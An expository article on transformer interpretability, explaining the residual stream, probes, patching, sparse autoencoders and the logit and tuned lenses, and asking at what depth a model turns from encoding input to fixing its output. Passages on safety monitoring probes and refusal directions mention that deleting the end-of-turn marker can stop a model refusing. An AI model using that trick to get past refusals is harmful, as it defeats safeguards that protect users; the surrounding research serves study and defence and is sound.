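# Where a neural network turns from recognising its input to determining its output

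## How a language model gets from text to a prediction

A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms the list of numbers that the previous layer produced. In a trained network, the first layers mostly describe the input and the last ones determine the output, which may be a label for a picture or the next word of a text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, try to find out where the network turns from recognising its input to determining its output, and whether this happens at a single depth. Language models make a good test case because their input and output are both words, so researchers can compare any layer with either.

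Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats this design as standard. These models process tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it and runs the model again.

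### One token on its way through the layers

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran text from a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The text was "musical chord into the intensities of its", and this example follows the position that holds "chord".

The model first looks up "chord" in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary token. The row is a vector, 768 numbers long in a small model and several thousand in a larger one. Older models add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, while most current ones encode position in the attention step instead.

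This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position and every layer adds its result to. The name and this description come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It does no processing of its own, and layers pass information to one another only through it. Whatever a layer adds stays until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

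A layer consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If *h<sub>l</sub>* is the residual stream as it enters layer *l*, then, in the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, the layer makes two updates:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

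Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before each block works on it. The plus sign means that each block computes a correction from the vector and adds it back in, rather than replacing the vector.

Attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel, is the only step that moves information between positions. At "chord", each head compares the current vector with the vectors at "chord" and every earlier position, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of what it copied from those positions. A mask blocks later positions, so "chord" can receive information from "musical" but not from "into". In each head, one pair of matrices determines how much weight each position gets, and another pair determines what the head copies.

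The MLP processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a kind of memory in which the first half of the block matches that position's vector against many learned patterns, and the second half adds a stored vector for each pattern in proportion to how well it matched.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector again and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Because every earlier step added to the residual stream, then ignoring the final rescaling, the score of "into" is the sum of contributions from the embedding, each head and each MLP.

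Even the embedding alone contributes to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which multiplies the embedding directly by the unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow each token, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". They therefore warn against thinking of the unembedding as the embedding in reverse.

### One vector, two jobs

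The vector at this position starts as "chord" and has to end as a prediction of "into". In general, the vector at position *i* starts as token *i*, and training rewards it for predicting token *i* + 1. The residual stream carries "chord" forward through every layer. This sometimes helps, as with "Barack", but it helps less when the next word depends on something several paragraphs back. Lys and colleagues suspect that the leftover input then interferes. Many models, though fewer of the very large ones, use the same table for embedding and unembedding. In these models, an unchanged "chord" vector would usually decode to "chord" again, so the layers have to move it away from where it started.

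There is a further demand on the vector. When the model later processes "its", the attention heads in each layer read from the residual stream at "chord" as it stands at that same layer. So the vector has to serve its own prediction and also stay useful to every position after it. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, show how both demands enter training. Let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be the prediction error at position *i* in a text of *T* tokens, and let θ<sub>i</sub> stand for the model's parameters as used at position *i*. The training signal that reaches position *i* is then

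$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big)$$

The first term improves the position's own prediction. The sum improves what the position supplies to later ones. Both run through the same vector.

Models may learn some features for the sake of the second term, or features that help with the next word may just happen to help later as well. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called these possibilities pre-caching and breadcrumbs, and separated them by training some models without the second term. On an artificial task that required preparing a value in advance, an ordinary two-layer transformer got its error below 0.1, while the models trained without the term stayed between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. On natural text, deleting the term made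 a model of GPT-2 size only slightly worse, which favours breadcrumbs, but the effect grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Hidden states do contain information about later words, which is consistent with either explanation. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a single hidden state from GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters, to predict the model's output beyond the next token, with more than 48% accuracy at some layers.

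Monea and colleagues tested whether the two jobs interfere by separating them. They inserted a placeholder after every input token and had the model predict only at the placeholders. Later positions could access the placeholders only briefly, so the input positions carried the lasting record. Prediction error fell at all five model sizes they trained, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, by 0.042 to 0.068 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of surprise). Part of this gain came from the extra computing step, since a control that had the same step but kept both jobs in one vector also improved. Separating the jobs accounts for about 0.02 nats, so they do compete in an ordinary transformer, though the effect on prediction error is small.

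Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, went further and used separate stacks of layers, with separate weights, to store context and to predict the next word. The context stack kept a readable record of the previous token up to its top layer. It never became a predictor, since a linear readout of the next word from it did only about as well as a table of word pairs. The predicting stack gradually lost the previous token as its prediction sharpened. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, which uses one stream for both jobs, the change was abrupt, and the error in reading off the previous token rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. This model had 92 million parameters, and the change may not occur at the same depth in large models.

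The design of a decoder-only language model doesn't fix the layer where it shifts from recognising its input to determining its output. The original transformer, built for translation, had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, with a clear boundary between them. Decoder-only models dropped that division. Every layer has the same form and applies the same two updates to a vector of the same width. If there is an input side, made of layers that mainly encode what the model read, and an output side, made of layers that mainly determine what it produces, they result from training, and finding where the input side ends requires measurement. Lys and colleagues found no sharply defined layer where the shift occurs, and different tokens in one sentence could shift at different depths.

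### The basic tools

The simplest measurement is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a layer's activations (the numbers the network computes for a given input). To probe for sentiment, researchers run positive and negative sentences through the model, train the classifier on one layer's activations, and test it on sentences it was not trained on. High accuracy means that the information is present, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it is not evidence that the model uses that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeats this caution. A related technique, the logit lens, applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate layer instead of training a classifier.

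Ablation tests whether a network uses a component, such as an attention head, an MLP or a whole layer, to produce its output. The experimenter replaces the component's contribution with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and records how the output changes. Using zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation, so a large change may be partly due to that.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another run to see how the output changes. In the standard example, given by Zhang and colleagues, noise added to the words "Space Needle" stops a model from answering "Seattle", and the experimenter then restores the clean activations one place at a time. If restoring an activation brings the answer back, that activation carried the missing fact.

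Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses an activation vector *x* through a long list of strengths *a*, from which it rebuilds an approximation *x̂*:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here σ is a simple non-linear function. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and large strengths, so most entries of *a* are zero for any given input. Each row of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a feature, which is a direction in activation space. A feature is usually active on few inputs, and people can often name it.

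Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the number of layers, so layer 14 of 28 sits at 0.5. It allows comparison between models of different sizes, and some evidence supports this use. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to the layers of a deeper, independently trained one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, also uses relative depth, numbering layers from 0 to 100.

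### Why the location matters

A monitor that detects what a model has recognised must read a layer where recognition has already happened. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes that Google now runs on the public service. An intervention must act before the model's output is settled. Locating a failure also helps an engineer work out what to repair. A model that answers a dangerous request may have failed to recognise the danger, or it may have recognised the danger and still not refused. More training in recognition would help in the first case but probably do little in the second.

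Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a failure that looks like the second kind. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 28 layers, 400 medical cases, of which 144 needed urgent action. The model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144, but a probe on its activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. That figure probably overstates how well the model distinguishes hazards, because physicians had written 132 of the hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, and a probe can score much higher by telling the two sources apart. Correcting the model's answers by changing its activations was much harder than detecting hazards from them. Adding a corrective vector at layer 23, where the probe did best, corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it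 had flagged. Strengthening hazard-related features at layer 14 changed no verdicts.

A sceptic can reply that the estimate of danger found by the probe was never the one that drives the answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) addresses this objection for beliefs in games, arguing that if an accurate estimate is available to the model and its action does not draw on it, the model has still failed to act on its own information. The paper calls this the belief-action gap and suggests that the fault may lie in how the model routes information between layers, well before any final decision.

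## What would count as a boundary between input and output

To say whether a failure lies in recognition or in what comes after it, an investigator has to define where recognition ends. The first step is to choose what to measure, and there are five different questions to ask about a layer:

- Does its vector resemble the token that the model has just read, or the token that it will predict?
- Which properties of the input or the output can a probe read from it?
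- Does changing it at one position alter only the prediction at that position, or later predictions as well?
- Can the model's preferred answer still change after it?
- Do particular inputs trigger its features, or do its features push particular words into the output?

Whether a layer counts as input or output can depend on the measure used. For example, a feature may become active whenever a text mentions Paris and still do little to make the model write about Paris, which is why *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives features separate scores for their input and output roles. Any claim about where the boundary lies therefore needs to include the measure used to find it.

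### Four tests of a clean separation

A clean boundary between input and output should show up as a sharp change, at the same depth under different measures. That depth should also be the same across tokens and tasks, and interventions should confirm it. A midpoint alone is weak evidence of a boundary, because any measure that starts low and ends high has one.

To put a number on sharpness, an investigator can rescale the measure to run from 0 to 1 and fit an S-shaped curve to it:

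$$m(l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(l - l_0)/w}}$$

Here *l*<sub>0</sub> is the layer where the change is half complete, and *w* sets how gradual it is. The measure climbs from 10% to 90% over about 4.4*w* layers. In a 32-layer model, this takes about two layers if *w* = 0.5, which is a boundary in the ordinary sense. If *w* = 6, it takes 26 layers, and *l*<sub>0</sub> is only the midpoint of a gradual change. However, the average over tokens will also look gradual if every token switches abruptly but at its own depth.

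Some definitions return a single layer whether or not the change is sharp. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and looked for the layer where the model's eventual answer rose most in the ranking of options. Even a network that changed very gradually would have such a layer, so the size of the rise matters. In a Qwen model with four billion parameters, the answer's average rank among four options went from 2.42 to 1.01 on one dataset, which is close to a complete switch. In a Llama model on another dataset, it went only from 2.72 to 1.97.

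Agreement between measures is the strongest evidence when they work in different ways, because two measures that both rely on the unembedding may agree for that reason alone. Csordás and colleagues used two measures that work differently. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that the logit lens started to approach the final prediction near the middle of the network, at about the depth where skipping a layer stopped having much effect on later tokens. Lys and colleagues, who measured resemblance to the input and output tokens, found the shift in Gemma-2-2B at around layer 17 of 26, or a relative depth of 0.65. This is somewhat deeper, but the two studies used different models as well as different measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

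The boundary should also stay at the same depth when the text or the task changes. In the passage about the Fourier transform, the vector at "intensities" no longer decoded to its own word by layer 7, while the vector at "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20. Changing the task seems to matter less, at least for multiple choice. The layer that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal identified was layer 25 in the Qwen model on all four datasets, though in the Llama model it moved from 18 to 23 on the hardest dataset.

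An experimenter can confirm a boundary by replacing what a layer encodes about the input. The output should change if the replacement happens before the boundary, and should hardly change if it happens after. Results in large models are rarely this clear, but Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found an equally abrupt change in a two-layer transformer they had trained to close nested brackets in the right order. When they used activation patching to restore the clean activations at the closing bracket, it repaired no answers before the second attention block and every answer after it.

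### An input that stays readable to the end

A toy example shows why a probe alone can't find the boundary. Suppose a network has no attention or normalisation, and its residual stream has only two coordinates, *x* for the input and *y* for the output. The input is +1 or −1, and the network has to answer with the opposite sign. The stream starts at (*x*, 0). Each of the four layers adds −*x*/4 to *y* and leaves *x* unchanged. The unembedding uses only *y*, and the sign of *y* is the answer.

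The table follows an input of +1. The last two columns show what happens if an experimenter flips *x* to −1 at that depth and lets the remaining layers run.

| After layer | State (*x*, *y*) | Input according to a probe on *x* | Final *y* if *x* is flipped here | Answer after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | plus |
| 1 | (1, −0.25) | +1 | +0.5 | plus |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | +1 | 0 | tie |
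| 3 | (1, −0.75) | +1 | −0.5 | minus |
| 4 | (1, −1) | +1 | −1 | minus |

Flipping *x* at different layers shows where its influence on the answer ends. If *x* is flipped after *k* layers, *y* has already reached −*k*/4 and the remaining 4 − *k* layers each add 1/4, so the final value is 1 − *k*/2. The flip therefore reverses the answer before layer 2 but not afterwards. The probe's accuracy doesn't show this change, because the probe is perfect at every layer, including the last, where *x* no longer has any influence on the answer.

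Even this network has no single boundary. A logit lens would favour the correct answer, "minus", from layer 1 onwards, an intervention places the change from input to output at layer 2, and *y* doesn't become as large as *x* until layer 4. If *x* were deleted at the end, a probe could still read the input from *y*, which is always a multiple of *x*.

The example exaggerates in two ways. It keeps input and output in separate coordinates, whereas Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding share some of the dimensions they use, but not all. It also never erases anything, and real models do. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which six attention heads in the third layer together removed about 90% of what one head in the first layer had written. Normally 12% of that head's output remained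 after the third layer's attention step, but 91% remained when the researchers hid the output from the six erasing heads.

Erasure can also make a component look as if it determines the output when it doesn't. Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicted "bottom", and multiplying the first-layer head's output by the unembedding suggested that the head promoted this word. But the head appeared to promote "bottom" just as much when Janiak and colleagues replaced its input with unrelated text, and later heads cancelled much of what it wrote. So a vector that resembles an output word may have little to do with why the model produces that word.

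### Readable is not the same as used

In principle, the input to a real model can be recovered from any layer, so a boundary can't be defined as the point where the input stops being recoverable by any method. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position of a standard decoder-only transformer, and that training preserves this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. Given the vectors at every position of a layer, their algorithm can reconstruct the exact text from left to right, trying tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the vector at each position. This applies even to the last layer, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that for GPT-2 the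 only difficulty is computing the solution efficiently.

A linear probe is a stricter test, since information can remain in a vector in a form that the probe can't use. It still may not show where the network turns from recognising its input to determining its output. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) gave seven language models prompts with time horizons from one day to 500 years. They projected the activations onto a direction taken from a probe, and the result followed the logarithm of the horizon at every depth, with an average *R*² above 0.9 in each model. Relative to the scale of the activations, however, the response to the horizon was strongest in the early to middle layers and then declined. Depending on the measure, an investigator could conclude from the same activations that the model encodes the horizon at every depth or that the encoding fades. Gupta and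 Shenk also found that the attention heads that represent the horizon most strongly are almost entirely different from the ones that use it.

The clearest mismatch comes from images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count shapes. Such a model splits an image into patches, which it treats much as a language model treats tokens, and produces its answer from an extra position called the CLS token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing that token with one from an image with a different count changed the answer only in the final layers. At the patches that contained shapes, probes recovered little about the count in the middle layers, even though swapping a patch there could change the answer. In the final layers, probes at these patches were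 more than 90% accurate, but swapping a patch did not affect the answer.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing to the CLS token in the middle layers, so it overwrites whatever the experimenter puts there. If so, the count could be read from the CLS token before it was settled. An investigator relying on probes would have located the handover at that token too early, and would have ranked the shape patches as most important just when they had stopped mattering.

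Sharma and colleagues' bracket model shows the same gap in a case where the correct algorithm is known. To close a bracket, the model needs to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could also read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions that encoded depth had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by one point.

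Other interventions, inside the attention calculation, showed that the model still uses depth, because the directions encoding it help determine where attention goes. An ablation with no effect is weaker evidence than an intervention that changes the output, since the model may have another way to reach the same result. Inspecting the probe more closely can't replace interventions either. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

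### Varying recognition and response independently

Another problem arises when an input property and an output nearly always occur together. Suppose an investigator wants to find where a model turns from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. The model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones. The investigator trains a probe to predict refusal, and at an early layer it is 95% accurate. A perfect detector of harm with no information about the response would be just as accurate, because it would be right about the 95 harmful prompts the model refused and the 95 harmless ones it answered, or 190 of the 200. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has determined its response by that layer.

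The same thing happens when researchers look for a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation on answered prompts from the average on refused ones. Suppose that harm adds a vector *h* to the activations and refusal adds a vector *r*. Of the 100 refused prompts, 95 are harmful, and of the 100 answered prompts, 5 are. The difference is then

$$\bar{a}_{\mathrm{refused}} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{answered}} = r + (0.95 - 0.05)\,h = r + 0.9\,h$$

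At a layer where the model has not yet computed anything about refusing, *r* is zero but the difference is still 0.9*h*. The layer therefore seems to encode refusal, and the estimated boundary is too early.

The remedy is to vary recognition and response independently, which takes all four combinations of prompt and response:

| Prompt | Response | Original sample | Balanced sample | Signal for harm | Signal for refusal |
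|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 95 | 50 | on | on |
| Harmful | Answers | 5 | 50 | on | off |
| Harmless | Refuses | 5 | 50 | off | on |
| Harmless | Answers | 95 | 50 | off | off |

Only ten prompts in the original sample can distinguish the two signals, compared with half of those in the balanced sample. Balancing therefore lowers the harm detector's accuracy at predicting refusal to 50%, which is chance, and cancels the *h* term in the difference. The investigator can then check at each layer whether harmful prompts that the model answers lie closer to the other harmful prompts or to the other answered ones. If they move from the harmful group to the answered group at some depth, that depth is a candidate boundary for this behaviour, and interventions on each signal can test it.

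Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, used this design on chat models, and Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, trained a classifier on the same four groups. Suitable prompts for the two mixed groups are hard to find. Harmful prompts that a model answers are often jailbreaks, which disguise the request with unusual wording that a probe might detect instead. Zhao and colleagues therefore used only straightforward instructions for this comparison. They also noticed that deleting the marker that closes the user's turn can stop a model from refusing a request, which makes it possible to change the response without changing the request.

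Similar confounds occur outside safety. When a model answers every question correctly, a signal for the truth is indistinguishable from a signal for the answer the model is going to give. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had this problem in three of its four main conditions, where accuracy was 100%. In the fourth, accuracy was 84%, and the model's preference before it answered matched its eventual answer even when that answer was wrong. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which tests yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, is designed to separate such signals. It chooses the layer to probe using questions where the evidence agrees with common sense, then tests the probe on held-out questions where they conflict. The probe must also give the opposite answer when a minimal edit reverses the causal direction, while control probes of the same form must stay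 at chance.

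## Reading each layer in the model's vocabulary

A language model's unembedding gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. An investigator can therefore check which tokens a vector points towards at any layer, without training a classifier or collecting labelled examples. By this measure, a layer belongs to the input side if the vector at "chord" still points towards "chord", and to the output side if it points towards "into".

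### The logit lens

Suppose that layer *k* adds *F<sub>k</sub>*(*h<sub>k</sub>*) to the residual stream, counting its attention block and its MLP together. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's final scores in terms of the vector at any earlier layer *l*:

$$\mathrm{scores} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big)\,W_U$$

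Here *W<sub>U</sub>* is the unembedding and *L* is the last layer. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

The investigator runs the model once on a text, saves the vector at each position and layer, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to each vector, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. These are the tokens the model would predict if every later layer added nothing. The lists form a grid with one column per position and one row per layer.

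The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. He applied it to the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, using the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 48 layers, a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Predictions from early layers were usually wrong but often sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", earlier layers predicted "oreceptor", while the model's final prediction was the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", earlier layers predicted "million" and the final prediction was a comma, but the abstract has "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually among the leading candidates.

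The lens would return nonsense if a network rotated its vectors at every layer, which it could do while still computing exactly the same function. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections make leaving a vector unchanged the easiest thing for a layer to learn, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

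### The input that seemed to vanish

nostalgebraist expected early layers to look like the input and late layers to look like the output, with a gradual flip in the middle. Instead, the input seemed to vanish after the first layer. He measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the vocabulary:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

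The divergence between the model's final prediction, *p*, and the lens's prediction at a given layer, *q*, was very large at the embedding, dropped sharply after the first layer, and then declined smoothly. He suggested that GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately converting each input into a guess about the output and then refining it.

Readers of the post questioned this, and he wrote an addendum. KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when *p* and *q* are swapped and doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A fall in divergence from the output therefore doesn't show that the vector has moved from the input towards the output.

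This effect can be large. At the embedding, the lens gives nearly all the probability to the input token. Suppose it gives each other token a probability of e<sup>−40</sup>, and the model's final prediction has an entropy (its average uncertainty) of 3 nats. If the final prediction gives the input token almost no probability, the divergence is about 40 − 3 = 37 nats. Now suppose that after the first layer the lens gives all 50,257 tokens equal probability. The divergence falls by nearly four fifths, to ln 50,257 − 3, or about 7.8 nats, although the lens's output now contains no information about the next word. The sharp drop that nostalgebraist saw, from values far above 30, could therefore come largely from the layer no longer favouring the input token so strongly.

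The addendum also measured each layer against the input. The divergence from the input still jumped after the first layer, but by far less. The input token's rank in the lens's list fell quickly but often stayed in the hundreds or thousands. Many input tokens therefore remained well above chance, since a token placed at random would have an average rank of about 25,000. The amount preserved depended on context, as the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed quite differently across the layers.

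His example with the word "plasma" shows that a token can drop out of the top guesses and still matter. The prompt contained "when people say plasma", and later "when people say" again. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" after the second "say", but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers. To copy the word, the model needed some record of it from earlier in the text. At the first "plasma", nostalgebraist found that the layers preserved the word strikingly well. In the comments on *interpreting GPT*, he suggested that rarer input tokens survive better, perhaps because later positions may need to copy them. But this doesn't explain why "G" and "PT" were not well preserved at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract.

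### Why the lens can mislead

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 and much less well on some other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-3, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the lens before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the lens's top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. They treated this as a fault because they wanted to know what the model was about to predict. An investigator looking for where the model still represents its input could instead see it as closer to the pattern nostalgebraist had expected in GPT-2.

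Still, the top guess shows only which token scores highest. Suppose the vector at "chord" gives "chord" a score of 5 and "into" a score of 3, with every other token near zero. The lens returns "chord", although the model has already computed its prediction, "into", and only needs to cancel the leftover input. The lens would also return "chord" if the model had computed nothing about the next word.

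A more serious problem arises when a layer represents information in different coordinates from the ones the unembedding uses. Take a vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no", and a residual stream (*x*, *y*) from which the unembedding takes *x* as the score for "yes" and *y* as the score for "no". Suppose that a middle layer stores evidence the other way round, with "yes" in *y* and "no" in *x*, and that every vector at this layer also has 3 added to *x*. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens then gives these results:

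| Model will answer | Vector at the middle layer | Logit lens | After swapping the coordinates and subtracting 3 from *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (3, 1) | yes | (1, 0), yes |
| no | (4, 0) | yes | (0, 1), no |

The layer's vector already contains the answer for each input, and a fixed change of coordinates recovers it. The logit lens does not show this, because it returns "yes" for both inputs.

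Belrose and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in real models. To detect changes of coordinates, they compared how the entries of the vectors vary together at different layers of EleutherAI's Pythia 12B model. Two entries with very high variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. After these were removed, layers were still less alike the further apart they were. The final layer often differed sharply from those before it, which is a problem for a method that uses the final layer's coordinates at every layer.

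The constant offset biases the logit lens towards particular words. If the lens were unbiased, each token's average probability over a large sample of text would be the same at every layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution under the logit lens diverged from the model's own by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average output of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters diverged from that of one with 12 billion by only 0.0068 bits. A word that the logit lens favours in an early layer may therefore have nothing to do with the text.

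### The tuned lens

To correct for these mismatches, Belrose and colleagues added a learned matrix *A<sub>l</sub>* and a learned vector *b<sub>l</sub>* for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The matrix and the vector together form the layer's translator. The matrix can rotate, stretch or swap coordinates, and the vector removes a constant offset. These are the two repairs in the last column of the table above. Documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software gives the same reason for training a translator, which is that a model may rotate, shift or stretch its representations from layer to layer.

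Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It adjusts each translator to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction *p*<sub>final</sub> on ordinary text:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(p_{\mathrm{final}}\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big]$$

Each translator starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. In the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the translators' predictions had lower error than the logit lens at every layer. The bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B also fell substantially. A translator trained on one layer usually performed only modestly worse on neighbouring layers, as expected if coordinates change gradually from layer to layer.

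#### Does the translator do the model's work for it?

A trained translator may also return predictions that the model has not yet computed at that layer. A tuned lens can learn which tokens tend to follow each other, as can the transformer without layers that Elhage and colleagues considered. The lens may therefore return "Obama" from the embedding of "Barack", before any layer has run. That is a fair estimate of the final output given the vector, but it does not show how far the model has got.

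Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's own final predictions, rather than the actual next words, to discourage it from learning information the model doesn't contain. This gives less protection against shortcuts that use information inside the model, because the final prediction depends on all the later layers, and the lens matches it better by predicting what those layers will do.

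"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens and the model rely on the same information. It finds the directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M whose removal most changes the tuned lens's prediction, then removes the same directions from the model by setting the activation along each to its average value. The rank correlation between the effects on the lens and on the model was 0.89, and no direction mattered greatly to the lens but little to the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens uses information the model also uses. It doesn't show that the model had already turned this information into a prediction at layer 18, since later layers may do that.

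Steady improvement with depth also does not show that the model is refining a guess. Even if a network only recognised its input until shortly before the end, its features would become more useful at each layer, so a translator trained on them would predict the output increasingly well.

Direct comparisons in Claude models support the worry. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, one prompt required the model to identify Mars before giving the answer "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38, with layers scaled from 0 to 100. The logit lens showed "Mars" before "red", and so did the Jacobian lens, which reads a layer by its average first-order effect on present and future output tokens. Another test used prompts that required the model to compute a known intermediate concept. For two kinds of prompt, in which the next token was just a full stop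 or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost none of these concepts.

Before about layer 33, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant *b<sub>l</sub>*. Without it, the two lenses gave nearly identical predictions. The constant is the same for every text, so this part of the improvement cannot depend on the input. However, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) studied other models and, after checking for bias from the training of the translators, concluded that the early guesses do reflect information in the early layers.

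The right lens therefore depends on the purpose. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens because it measures how close a layer already is to a state from which the answer can be read directly, whereas the tuned lens estimates what that state will become after more processing. The logit lens is likely to place the boundary too late, because it misses predictions represented in other coordinates, and the tuned lens is likely to place it too early, because its translators can predict what later layers will compute. When the two lenses give very different depths, the depth of the change remains uncertain.

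#### What both lenses miss

Like probes, both lenses find only correlations, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out in a survey of interpretability for AI safety. Both also miss some contributions. For example, an attention head may write something that doesn't resemble the answer until a later MLP transforms it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that such a head scores low under either lens, just like a head that does nothing. Activation patching can distinguish the two.

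Function vectors make a model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, when an experimenter adds them to its residual stream. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) decoded function vectors from six models and found few tokens related to the correct outputs. The largest improvement from a tuned lens was in a Mistral model, where the share of correct tokens rose from 3.4% to 5.3%. However, this tuned lens could only rescale coordinates, not rotate them. A full translator might do better, so the result is stronger evidence against the logit lens than against tuned lenses in general.

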